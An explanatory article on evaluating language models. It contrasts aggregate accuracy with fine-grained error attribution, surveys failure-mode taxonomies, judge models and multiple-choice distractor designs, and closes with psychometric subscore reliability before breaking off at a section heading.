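# Fine-grained error attribution and aggregate accuracy in evaluating language models

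## What does error attribution add to an accuracy score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. The models here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take in and produce text. Each question or task is called an item and usually comes with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers consider correct. Scoring produces a metric, which is usually a single number (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). That number is very often aggregate accuracy, the share of all items that the model gets right. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly has an aggregate accuracy of 80%.

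Error attribution examines the other 200 answers, which the model got wrong. An evaluator assigns each one to a failure mode, a named kind of mistake that the evaluator judges to have produced it, such as misreading the question, dropping a condition, or getting a sum wrong. The list of failure modes, with their definitions, is a taxonomy. The resulting breakdown of errors by kind is meant to let a reader trace a reported result back to particular errors and their causes.

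### What the single number does well

Plain accuracy is easy to measure once the items and reference answers exist, because a program can then score thousands of responses without anyone reading them. The US standards institute NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

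Accuracy scores also let anyone compare models that were tested on the same items under the same scoring rule. There is some evidence that the resulting rankings hold beyond a single benchmark. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how researchers retrained the main image classifiers of the 2010s on a deliberately messy dataset and found that they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, the leading benchmark of that period. The accuracies themselves do not carry over, even between similar datasets. Rankings of language models are harder to trust, because nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on, and because adding a few weak models to the comparison can reorder the leaders on benchmarks that pool many tasks.

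Accuracy is hard to dispute, at least when items have short, definite answers. For longer answers, evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that grades or labels another model's output, which leaves more room for dispute. Even then, correctness is easier to agree on than the cause of an error. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had native speakers and a judge model assess the same responses to maths problems. They agreed almost perfectly on which answers were right, but hardly at all on whether a particular failure mode had caused the wrong ones.

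### From test grids to transcripts

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that a single aggregate statistic makes it hard to tell where a model fails and how to fix it. Their alternative, CheckList, borrows from software testing. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are linguistic capabilities (vocabulary, negation, the order of events) and whose columns are types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with an obvious right answer. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city in a complaint about an airline, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the model rate its tone as more positive.

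Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on systems that classify the sentiment of a text. One of them, built on the language model RoBERTa, was 94.8% accurate on a standard sentiment benchmark. It failed only 2.6% of the tests with sentences like "The food is not poor". But it failed 30.2% of those in which a neutral aside came between the negation and the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", and three commercial systems failed at least 98% of them. In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

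In CheckList, the tester decides beforehand which kind of mistake an item can expose, so a failed negation test automatically counts as a negation failure. In error attribution, the evaluator starts with a wrong answer to an ordinary item, which could have many causes, and works out which mistake produced it. The answer alone is rarely enough for this, so the evaluator needs the transcript, which is the full text the model produced on the item, including any written reasoning and, if the model works as an agent, actions such as web searches or file edits.

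Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, grant that pass-or-fail scoring is simple, scales well and appears objective, but object that it ignores the process. If one coding agent fails a task through a minor syntax error and another fails by deleting an entire branch of the project's code, both score zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, now takes a similar position in its official guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It describes mean accuracy as useful for headlines but insufficient on its own, and advises evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs, which may show models misinterpreting instructions, producing formatting errors or subtly refusing the task.

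Misinterpreted instructions and formatting errors are different kinds of failure, as this invented test item shows: "A bakery baked 40 loaves and sold all but 12. How many did it sell?" The reference answer is 28. A model that answers 12 has probably misinterpreted "all but", which is a semantic failure mode because the mistake concerns what the words mean. If the model works out 28 but writes "twenty-eight" where the scoring program accepts only digits, or hits the length limit before it states its answer, that is a technical failure mode. The item counts as wrong even though the model interpreted the question correctly and solved it. An arithmetic slip (40 − 12 = 38) is neither, since the model interpreted the question correctly and the program read the answer correctly.

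Each of these mistakes lowers the model's score by one item. But someone deciding whether to let the model read contracts should worry much more about the "all but" error than the "twenty-eight" error, which a small change to the scoring program would fix. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026), whose taxonomy includes both semantic and technical failures, warns that a wrong answer on a reasoning benchmark may not be due to weak reasoning.

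### Shares and rates

Suppose three hypothetical models answer the same 1,000 items. For simplicity, each wrong answer has exactly one of two labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Misreadings | Arithmetic slips | Misreadings as a share of errors | Misreadings as a rate over all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 7% |
| C | 80% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% | 18% |

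A and C both have 80% accuracy but make very different errors. C misreads nearly one question in five and hardly ever gets a sum wrong. The accuracy score can't show this difference, which is the simplest argument for error attribution.

The comparison of A with B is where people go wrong. Misreadings make up 70% of B's errors and only 50% of A's, so a reader who sees two pie charts will probably conclude that B is the worse reader. B is the better one. It misreads 70 questions where A misreads 100. The error share divides misreadings by all errors, whereas the error rate divides them by all items, and the two are connected by the model's overall error rate:

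share = rate ÷ (1 − accuracy)

Misreadings make up 50% of model A's errors (0.10 ÷ 0.20) and 70% of model B's (0.07 ÷ 0.10). From A to B, the misreading rate falls by 30% while the total error rate falls by 50%. The share of one kind of error rises whenever that kind shrinks by a smaller proportion than the total, so a rising share is compatible with a model that makes fewer errors of every kind. Comparing how often two models misread therefore requires rates, though shares are useful for deciding what to work on next within one model.

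The distinction between shares and rates matters because not everyone publishes rates. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) observes that published catalogues of failure modes give each category's share, meaning its probability once an error has occurred. Shares cause little trouble when the counts are published with them. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of derivations in theoretical physics, notes beside its charts that the bars show shares among errors, and it prints the counts. On the 279 subquestions that ask for published results, 20 of the 31 errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were incomplete or unsupported arguments, and 29 of the 47 errors by the model GLM-5.2 were calculation errors. These shares are similar, at 65% and 62%, but the corresponding rates are about 7% and 10% of all subquestions. The two kinds of error also need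 different repairs, since a computer check can catch a wrong coefficient but somebody still has to supply a missing argument.

The same benchmark includes a real example similar to the change from A to B. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on problems that change a condition of the original theory, with and without tools for symbolic computation and retrieval. Across 209 pairs of answers, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with tools, while conceptual errors stayed at a similar level and so became more common relative to calculation errors.

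An error rate depends on what is in the benchmark. Suppose model A makes 100 arithmetic slips on a benchmark of 1,000 items, only 400 of which involve arithmetic. It slips on 10% of all items but on 25% of the items where a slip was possible. With the same skill, it would make about 225 slips on a benchmark with 900 arithmetic items. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) corrects for this with a "normalized error rate", the number of errors of one type divided by the number of examples in which that type could occur. On its tasks, physics had the highest rate of variable errors, at 14.5%. In a variable error, a model retrieves the right equation but mismatches it with the variables or units. The correction works well for arithmetic but does less for misreading, because a model can misread any item that has words in it.

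### From the number back to the cause

For a breakdown of errors to be traceable, a reader must be able to walk back along a chain. With the bakery question as one of model A's misreadings, the chain runs like this:

1. The reported number: model A misreads 10% of items.
2. The items: the 100 questions behind that figure, with their exact wording and reference answers.
3. The responses: what the model wrote on each, here a transcript ending in "12".
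4. The labels: "misreading", from a person or a judge model.
5. The evidence for each label: a passage in the transcript, such as "so the bakery sold 12 loaves".
6. The cause: the phrase "all but" threw the model off, and it would have answered 28 had the question said that 12 loaves were left over.

Computing plain accuracy requires only the items, the responses and a score for each response, all of which exist after every benchmark run. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding this data once they have computed the total, and offers OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, as a remedy. Responses alone can still be hard to interpret a year later, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to also record the model version,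 the provider and all the settings, and to keep the judge model's logs.

Error attribution adds error labels, supporting evidence and causes to an accuracy score, but only if the underlying data is available. A pie chart of failure modes published without transcripts labels the errors but gives readers no way to check the labels, which makes it harder to verify than an accuracy score published with its item-level data.

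Inferring the cause from the evidence is also harder than the other steps. Anyone who reads "so the bakery sold 12 loaves" can confirm that the transcript goes wrong there. But a model that had simply copied the last number in the question might have written the same sentence. Saying that "all but" caused the error implies that different wording would have changed the model's response, and the transcript doesn't show whether it would have.

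### Four levels of error

Arbuzov and colleagues offer useful terms for describing this gap. Their paper is about making models reliable within a limited area of use, such as contract review, and they argue that people who analyse language-model errors routinely fail to distinguish between four things.

The lowest level consists of failure events, the observed errors, which here are model A's 200 wrong answers. Researchers sort these events into categories, here "misreading" and "arithmetic slip", which form the second level. Researchers choose the categories, so another evaluator could split misreadings into lost negations, wrong references and dropped conditions, and report four categories instead of two for the same model. The third level consists of latent failure modes, the underlying patterns that the categories are meant to capture and that nobody observes directly. Arbuzov and colleagues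 treat the categories as "a noisy proxy" for these patterns and admit that no one has independently measured how faithful the proxy is. The last level contains the interventions an engineer can make, such as giving the model a calculator or forcing its output into a fixed format.

Interventions do not line up with categories one to one. Access to a Python interpreter, for instance, can remove parts of the errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates all at once. To choose among interventions, Arbuzov and colleagues write down how much of the total error a set of them would remove:

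removed share = Σᵢ pᵢ × maxⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of errors in category i, and rᵢⱼ is the fraction of those errors that intervention j removes. Only the best intervention in the set counts for each category. Suppose a calculator removes every arithmetic slip and no misreadings. For model A the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, so the calculator removes half the errors and accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. For model C the sum is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, so accuracy rises only from 80% to 82%. An engineer can use the error breakdown to predict how much the same repair would help each model, even though both start with the same score.

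However, the prediction depends on accurate labels. Suppose that in 40 of A's 100 "arithmetic slips", the model did the arithmetic correctly but took the wrong numbers from the question. A calculator wouldn't fix those 40, so A would score 86%.

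## How is a wrong answer assigned to a failure mode?

When a model answers "12" to the bakery question, an evaluator has four main ways to label the mistake. A person can read the answer and pick a failure mode from a fixed list. A judge model can pick from the same list. Alternatively, the judge model can describe the mistake in its own words, and the evaluator builds the list afterwards from thousands of such descriptions. Or the evaluator can turn the question into a multiple-choice item and include "12" as the option for anyone who misreads "all but", so that the choice itself supplies the label. (Some methods skip the reading altogether and infer a model's skills from its scores, and others apply hand-written rules to its reasoning.)

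### People with a fixed list

*Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a taxonomy of errors, the Misattribution Framework, with 6 primary and 15 secondary categories. The taxonomy is based on failures in real chatbot conversations and on earlier academic classifications. Annotators applied it to 21,702 answers, mostly in Chinese, from the chatbots ERNIE Bot and Hunyuan. The resulting dataset, AttriData, contains 8,026 answers with an error label.

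| Primary category | Secondary categories | Labelled errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning capability | Process error, result error | 4,839 |
| Knowledge ability | Hallucination, incorrect answer | 1,925 |
| Instruction following | Wrong content, wrong format, wrong length | 725 |
| Response quality | Truncation, repetition, refusal, missing answers, irrelevant material, typos | 400 |
| Other errors | Others | 129 |
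| Safety | Safety | 8 |

Three annotators independently compared each answer with the question and the reference answer, and scored it from 0 to 3. For any score below 3, they also chose the most relevant secondary category. A senior expert reviewed their work and settled disagreements. The annotators agreed well on the categories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.832 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

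Annotators need the whole response because different errors can lead to the same wrong answer. For example, a question asks for the probability that a letter drawn at random from the word "polynomial" is an "n", which is 1/10. One response counts two n's among the ten letters and answers 1/5, which is a process error. Another correctly counts one "n" but still answers 1/5, which is a result error.

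Some categories are less informative. "Incorrect answer" applies when the response to an objective question doesn't match the right answer, as in the example of a multiple-choice question on which the model wrote just "D". This label repeats the score without identifying a cause. Other categories overlap. When a user asked for ten Chinese books and the model listed four, the error was labeled as wrong content, though one could argue for wrong length.

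Annotators could choose only one category per answer, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not account for answers with several distinct errors. The number of errors in each category also depends on the mix of questions. Maths and reasoning questions make up 52% of AttriData, so it is unsurprising that 60% of the labelled errors are reasoning errors.

### A judge model with a fixed list

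Chatbot companies collect too many conversations for people to read. Xu and colleagues therefore built a judge model, MisAttributionLLM, by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 18,806 of the AttriData examples. They tested it on the other 2,896. For each answer, the judge outputs an explanation, one failure mode and a score, in that order.

Of the answers the trained model flagged, 98.5% contained an error, and it flagged 95.6% of all answers that contained one. It was less accurate at categorizing errors, matching the annotators' category with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for GPT-4 and 44.1% for Qwen2.5-7B before training. We can infer almost nothing from the overall figure about accuracy on rare categories such as safety errors, since the entire dataset contains only eight of them.

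The trained judge's lead over GPT-4 probably comes partly from learning AttriData's conventions. On AttriData, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.935, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4. On AlignBench, a different set of Chinese questions, the two correlations were nearly equal (0.779 and 0.786). The AlignBench comparison covered only the scores, not the failure modes.

Xu and colleagues also trained a version without the failure-mode labels. It caught 99.8% of errors, but only 34.8% of the errors it reported were real, about what a judge would get by flagging every answer. They conclude that a judge needs the labels to recognise errors reliably. But its scores correlated with human scores at 0.838, so it could evidently tell good answers from bad ones. It may never have learned to write "NULL" when there was no error to name.

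The wording of the list also matters. The judge's Chinese instructions define a format error correctly, but the English ones define it as a failure to meet "content standards", which is what a content error is supposed to be.

An evaluator can also use an off-the-shelf judge and give it detailed rules. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, tested three models on 285 geometry and planning problems, which a program or simulator scored automatically. For every attempt that scored below 0.6 out of 1, a version of GPT-5.2 picked exactly one of five labels:

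- Evasion/Forfeit: the model declined or returned something empty.
- Trivialized/Misframed: it solved an easier problem.
- Runaway Overthinking: it reasoned at length without producing a usable answer.
- Local-Only: the parts make sense, but the whole breaks a constraint.
- Near-Miss: almost everything is right.

The judge received the problem, the response, the scoring program's report, the model's reasoning where the developer makes it available, and a "task card" with rules for choosing a label. For example, the card for Delaunay triangulation, which connects a set of points into triangles according to a geometric rule, assigns Local-Only when many triangles are missing or extra and Near-Miss when only one or a few are. If the program can't extract a list of triangles from the response, the card's rule for close cases assigns Evasion/Forfeit, regardless of how much work the model did.

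Rules like these make labels easy to reproduce, because any two judges who count correctly will agree. But the labels mostly describe how far the output was from correct. Without tools, 68% of GPT-5.2's judged failures were labeled Evasion/Forfeit, which does not necessarily mean that the model gave up on that many.

### Building the list from the errors

A fixed list can return only the mistakes its authors thought of. ErrorMap, the method that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues developed, starts without a list.

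In the first stage, a judge model (OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b) receives the item, the wrong response, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct responses from other models. The correct responses are most useful when the reference answer is only a letter or a number, because they show what a full solution looks like. The judge works out which steps or facts a correct solution requires and checks the wrong response against each one, quoting a passage as evidence. It then identifies the first major error, summarises it and gives it a short title in its own words.

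One published example is a problem from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics. The task is to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers, and the solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite noted that none of the numbers can exceed 12 and let a be the largest. It found no solutions for a = 12 or a = 11, and found 10, 10, 1 for a = 10. It then checked all three orderings and listed each as a solution. But its final answer contained only (1, 10, 10), so the answer was marked wrong.

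| What a correct solution requires | The judge's assessment |
|---|---|
| Show that no number exceeds 12 | Correct |
| Put the numbers in order to avoid duplicate work | Correct |
| Try every possible value of the largest number | Partially correct: the search stops at 10 |
| Find 10, 10, 1 | Correct |
| List every ordering | Partially correct: the final answer has one |
| Conclude that no other solutions exist | Missing |

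The judge gave the error the title "Incomplete solution set".

In the second stage, a model reads the titles from all the wrong answers in batches of 500, along with how often each title occurs, and proposes categories. It revises the categories with every new batch and reviews the final list, which can have at most 25 categories and no vague ones such as "Other". The model then assigns each title to the category that fits best, 50 titles at a time. For example, "Incomplete solution set" goes under "Missing Required Element". The same procedure can split a category into subcategories, up to three layers deep.

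The model that makes this assignment is given the titles and the categories but not the responses. Based on the title "Incomplete solution set" alone, "Incomplete Reasoning" and "Counting/Enumeration Error", which includes omitted cases, would also be reasonable choices. The transcript points to a more specific error, because the model answering the question had found all three solutions but failed to carry them over into its final answer.

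The instructions for the first stage make that diagnosis less likely. They tell the judge to describe a weakness in the model's thinking rather than in its technical execution, and to replace a title such as "Wrong multiple choice selection" with the reasoning error behind it. This helps when there is such an error, but when a model solves the problem and then writes down the wrong answer, the instructions give the judge a reason to look for a deeper fault that may not exist.

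### The first major error

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues focus on the first major error because an early mistake often makes every later step wrong. If a model misreads "all but", there is little point in criticising the subtraction that follows. The rule also gives each wrong answer exactly one label, which keeps counting simple.

But the first flaw in a response need not be the one that made the answer wrong. In the cubes problem, the model's search was incomplete well before it wrote its final answer. The untried cases contain no further solutions, so a more thorough search would have produced the same final answer and the same score. (With 9 as the largest number, for example, the other two cubes would have to add up to 1,272, and no two cubes do.) The word "major" lets the judge ignore such flaws, but the judge must then decide which flaws mattered by reading the response, without rerunning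 anything.

The rule also hides later mistakes. Model A in the earlier table has 100 misreadings and 100 arithmetic slips. Suppose 30 of the misread answers also contain a later arithmetic slip. The labels would still show 100 misreadings, so an engineer who fixed them all would expect accuracy to rise from 80% to 90%. It would rise only to 87%, because those 30 answers would still have the wrong arithmetic.

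### What ErrorAtlas found

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on the results of 83 models on 35 datasets. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, around 7,000 in all, and obtained ErrorAtlas, a general taxonomy of 17 categories. An evaluator can reuse these categories for other models and skip the step that generates them.

The most common category was Missing Required Element, with 15.6% of the sampled errors, followed by Specification Misinterpretation (11.5%) and Logical Reasoning Error (9.1%). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the first two. However, these percentages come from one collection of 35 datasets, 14 of which test whether a model can call software functions correctly.

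Whether an answer is marked as an omission also depends on what the reference answer includes. One question is about what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient, tolcapone, and explained what the drug does. The judge recorded an omission because the reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients. Some people asking this would want the full list, but others would be content with GPT-4o's answer.

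According to Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, about 44% of model errors on three hard benchmarks were only weakly related to reasoning and looked more like technical problems, such as computation errors, missing elements and miscounts. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, test knowledge and reasoning, and the third is Omni-MATH.

Half of the 44% comes from computation errors, which make up 22% of the roughly 2,700 errors. The definition of that category includes "faulty derivations". In one published example, a model had to work out how many regions nine planes create. It used a formula that holds only for planes in general position, which these were not, and got 166 instead of 48. ErrorAtlas counts this as a computation error, but the model made a false assumption about the problem, which a calculator would not have corrected. If computation errors are considered part of reasoning, the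 figure falls to 22%.

The breakdown is more useful for comparing two versions of a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher on average than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash on HELM Capabilities, a suite of five benchmarks. ErrorMap showed that Pro made considerably fewer computation errors and fewer errors of incomplete reasoning. Both models were tested on the same benchmark, so their error counts can be compared directly. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that a customer might pay for Pro for tasks where calculation matters and use Flash for writing text.

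ErrorMap's results on MMLU-Pro can be compared with a manual analysis by the benchmark's makers, who attributed 39% of GPT-4o's errors to reasoning, 35% to a lack of specific knowledge, 12% to calculation, 4% to misunderstanding the question and 10% to other causes. ErrorMap produced five categories with a similar distribution, except that two of them correspond to a single manual category and none to "other". The similarity is encouraging, but it is only between totals, so the two analyses may still have assigned individual errors to different categories.

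### How good are the labels?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that 95.2% of the errors they analysed fit one of ErrorAtlas's 17 categories. High coverage is weak evidence that the categories are right, because a taxonomy with the single category "mistake" would cover 100% of errors.

The ErrorMap paper also reports 92% accuracy on a test in which a second model (Qwen2.5-72B) saw an error with two labels, the one ErrorMap had assigned and another drawn at random from the taxonomy, and chose the better fit. Guessing would score 50% on this test, compared with about 6% if the model had to choose among all 17 labels in the taxonomy.

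The bigger problem is that the test rarely detects near misses. Suppose an error belongs under Incomplete Reasoning but ErrorMap put it under Missing Required Element. The correct category will be the random alternative only one time in 16. Otherwise, the second model compares Missing Required Element with something like Unit Conversion Error or Inappropriate Refusal, and it will usually choose the closer label. If 30% of all labels were near misses, even a flawless checker would reject only about 2% of labels (0.30 × 1/16), and the measured accuracy would be 98%.

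Choosing from a full list can be much harder. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to pick the misconception behind a pupil's maths mistake from a list of 55. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 54.5% of the time. Mistral-7B was the best at detecting that a pupil had made a mistake but the worst at identifying the misconception, which it got right at most 25.5% of the time. The test used small models and human errors, so the numbers don't carry over to ErrorMap, but they show that a model can be good at detecting mistakes and still be bad at diagnosing them.

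ErrorMap's first stage was tested separately. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 91.1% of the judge's diagnoses, but it only had to approve or reject a finished explanation, so it might have accepted some that were plausible but wrong. In a more informative test, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated the diagnoses with reworded prompts and compared 100 pairs of titles by hand. In 75 pairs, the titles described the same error, differing at most in precision. In the other 25, they described different errors. Some of those 25 pairs might still end up in the same broad category, and an answer can contain more than one error. Even so, 25% is a high rate of disagreement given that the answers hadn't changed.

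The taxonomy held up fairly well when rebuilt from a larger sample with a reworded prompt, as 88% of the original categories had a counterpart in the new version. The matching was lenient, though, and paired "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error", for instance. With a smaller sample and a smaller model, only 52% had a counterpart, although these included most of the common categories.

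Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) used more safeguards to derive the taxonomy in *PetriBench*. Their benchmark consists of puzzles about Petri nets, diagrams where tokens move between places according to fixed rules. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol examined each of 2,960 failed responses and described the earliest point at which the reasoning went wrong. It could use a Petri net solver to check its claims about a puzzle. Another agent drew up a detailed list of failure modes from these descriptions, without knowing which model or task each came from, and a person merged them into five. A fresh agent then labelled all 2,960 failures without seeing the earlier category assignments, and could leave a failure unlabelled if there was too little evidence.

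The design also includes a plausibility check. One of the five failure modes, drawing an invalid general conclusion about a net, should not occur in two of the puzzle types, because they only ask for a number of steps or states. The agent never used that label for those puzzles, which Koussios and colleagues call strong evidence that the labels are valid. This rules out careless labelling, but an agent could avoid an inapplicable label just by reading the puzzle, and the check doesn't test whether it chose correctly among the other four.

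The counts also can't serve as error rates, because the sample includes at most three failures for each combination of model, difficulty, task and answer type. A model that failed 300 puzzles of one kind therefore contributes as many failures as a model that failed three.

### Wrong options that each encode one mistake

Multiple-choice tests can assign failure modes without a judge, because the test writer links each wrong option to a specific error in advance. The bakery question could offer the correct answer, 28, along with 12 for misreading "all but", 38 for a slip in the subtraction and 52 for adding instead of subtracting. Anyone with the item-level data can then recompute the labels.

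Educators use this design for pupils. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) uses Eedi, a set of 1,869 school maths questions with 4,370 wrong options, each labelled with the misconception that would lead to it. The options cover 1,604 different misconceptions, only 23 of which appear in at least 15 options. For most misconceptions, a test would offer only a few chances to detect the mistake in a model.

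To identify a model's error precisely, a multiple-choice question needs wrong options that each contain a specific error. The instructions for writing *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark about hospital discharge summaries, call for wrong options such as the correct bacterium with the wrong antibiotic susceptibility. Some options form a minimal pair with the correct answer, meaning that they differ from it in exactly one clinical detail. A model that picks one of these can have got only that detail wrong.

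Guessing undermines the method. A model that guesses on 120 four-option questions will get about 30 right and pick each type of wrong option about 30 times, and a naive evaluator would record 90 diagnosed mistakes. In *ADAGE* (2026), a set of analogy questions in several languages, models performed close to chance on the Amharic questions, and their errors fell almost evenly on the three types of wrong option (32.9%, 34.7% and 32.4%). Stronger models clearly favored some types over others. An even spread is therefore a sign that a model's choices don't reveal the cause of its errors.

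Models can also make mistakes that none of the answer options represents. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, wrote 296 questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria and assigned each wrong option to one of four misunderstandings. For a proverb about sharing resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family, one wrong option says to divide everything into equal individual portions, which the researchers classify as a "Western default". They also put a sample of the questions to eight models without options. A native-speaking linguist judged that 93% of the answers to the English versions were primarily hallucinations, meaning that the models had made things up. None of the four misunderstandings covers made-up answers, so the multiple-choice version could not have revealed this problem.

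### Mistakes behind correct answers

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analyse only failures, on the premise that success on a task "necessarily proves competence" whereas a failure can have many causes. They are right about failures, but a model can also reach the correct answer by misreading the question. Suppose the bakery had sold all but 20 of its 40 loaves. A model that takes "all but 20" to mean 20, as before, would answer 20, which is correct, so no judge would see the response.

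The Igbo questions suggest that this can happen on a large scale. On the 59 questions that the linguist assessed, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 97.2% and 26.0% of the time. Explaining a custom is harder than recognising it, and only one person rated the explanations, so the gap doesn't mean that nearly all the correct choices were lucky. But Uzor and colleagues also found that shuffling the options significantly lowered the accuracy of four of the eight models, which would not happen if those models simply knew the answers.

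Correct answers with faulty reasoning cause two problems for ErrorMap. They can mislead the judge, which uses other models' correct responses as a guide to what a solution requires. They also make the error counts too low, since a misreading counts only if it leads to a wrong answer. AttriData is a partial exception because its annotators read all the answers and reserved the top score for those without errors. To estimate how often a model misreads questions, an evaluator would also have to examine a sample of its correct answers.

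## When does a breakdown by category say more than the total score?

A breakdown by category adds information only if models with similar total scores differ in their rates of particular errors, and only if those differences would recur on new items. Even perfect labeling doesn't guarantee this. For example, if misreadings make up half of every model's errors, a model with 80% accuracy misreads 10% of items and a model with 90% accuracy misreads 5%, so the misreading rates can be calculated from the accuracy scores.

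An evaluator can check both conditions without reading any transcripts. The check needs a table showing which items each model got right, and the items (not the errors) must be sorted into categories, such as chemistry questions or questions with a negation. A model's score on one category is called a subscore. Most of what follows also applies to the rate of a failure mode, since that rate describes only part of the results too. Educational testers have studied subscores for decades because schools and candidates want to know what to work on.

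### Haberman's criterion

An observed subscore is partly luck, because another set of chemistry questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different number. The true subscore is the average a test taker would get over all such equivalent sets. Write s for the observed subscore and sₜ for the true one. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed subscores that comes from variation in true ones:

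reliability = Var(sₜ) ÷ Var(s)

It also equals the correlation between scores on two equivalent forms of the test. It ranges from 0, when differences in scores are due entirely to luck, to 1, when luck has no effect on them.

The statistician Shelby Haberman proposed comparing two ways of estimating the true subscore, one from the observed subscore and the other from the total score. The yardstick is how much better each estimate does than simply giving everybody the average subscore. Testers call this the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. For an estimate e, with E standing for the average over all test takers:

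PRMSE = 1 − E[(e − sₜ)²] ÷ Var(sₜ)

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive its value for both estimates. The best linear estimate from the observed subscore has a PRMSE equal to the subscore's reliability. For the best linear estimate from the total score, with xₜ as the true total, the result is:

PRMSE of the total = ρ²(sₜ, xₜ) × reliability of the total

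Here ρ²(sₜ, xₜ) is the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total. Haberman's criterion is that a subscore adds value only if its reliability exceeds the PRMSE of the total. A total can estimate the true subscore better than the observed subscore does. For example, 15 chemistry questions are a noisy measure of chemistry ability, and if that ability correlates strongly with ability in other subjects, 500 questions on those subjects can be a better measure.

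Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, analyse an exam for doctors in residency training that has six subscores. The second subscore has a reliability of 0.59, while the total score predicts the true value of that subscore with a proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) of 0.68. The total is therefore a better guide to a doctor's ability in that area than the subscore itself. The first subscore is much more useful, with a reliability of 0.86 against a PRMSE of 0.44 for the total. Its correlation with the rest of the exam, corrected for unreliability, is only 0.41, compared with 0.82 for the second.

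Suppose a language model benchmark includes 40 items that hinge on a negation. Across the tested models, the negation subscore has a reliability of 0.80, the total score has a reliability of 0.95, and the true subscore correlates with the true total at 0.80. The PRMSE of the total is then 0.80² × 0.95 = 0.61. The subscore passes because its PRMSE of 0.80 is higher. If the correlation were 0.95 instead, the total's PRMSE would be 0.95² × 0.95 = 0.86, and the subscore would fail.

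Reliability also depends on which models are tested. A subscore from those 40 items would be less reliable across ten nearly equal frontier models than across a hundred models of all sizes, because the true subscores would vary less while random error stayed about the same.

Real subscores often fail. Sinharay and his co-authors give the figures for a test for prospective primary-school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

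| Subject | Reliability of the subscore | PRMSE of the total | PRMSE of a weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics passes. The remedy in the last column is to combine the subscore and the total into one estimate, a weighted average. A fictional candidate, Mary, scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, although her total is close to average. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 from her subscore alone, 18.3 from her total alone, and 14.4 from the weighted average. The weighted average is the most accurate of the three in every subject, though it may be awkward to explain to Mary why her reading affects her mathematics score.

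Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 operational tests, 16 of which had no subscore that added value beyond the total score. Simulations suggested that to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after correction for unreliability.

They also cut the teachers' test into three shorter, equivalent forms with ten mathematics and ten science questions each. On the first form, 373 candidates scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, so a teacher would probably have sent them to extra mathematics lessons. On the other two forms, only 49% and 50% of these candidates scored higher in science than in mathematics. Many published breakdowns of language-model results have categories with ten items or fewer.

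### Eight subjects on Humanity's Last Exam

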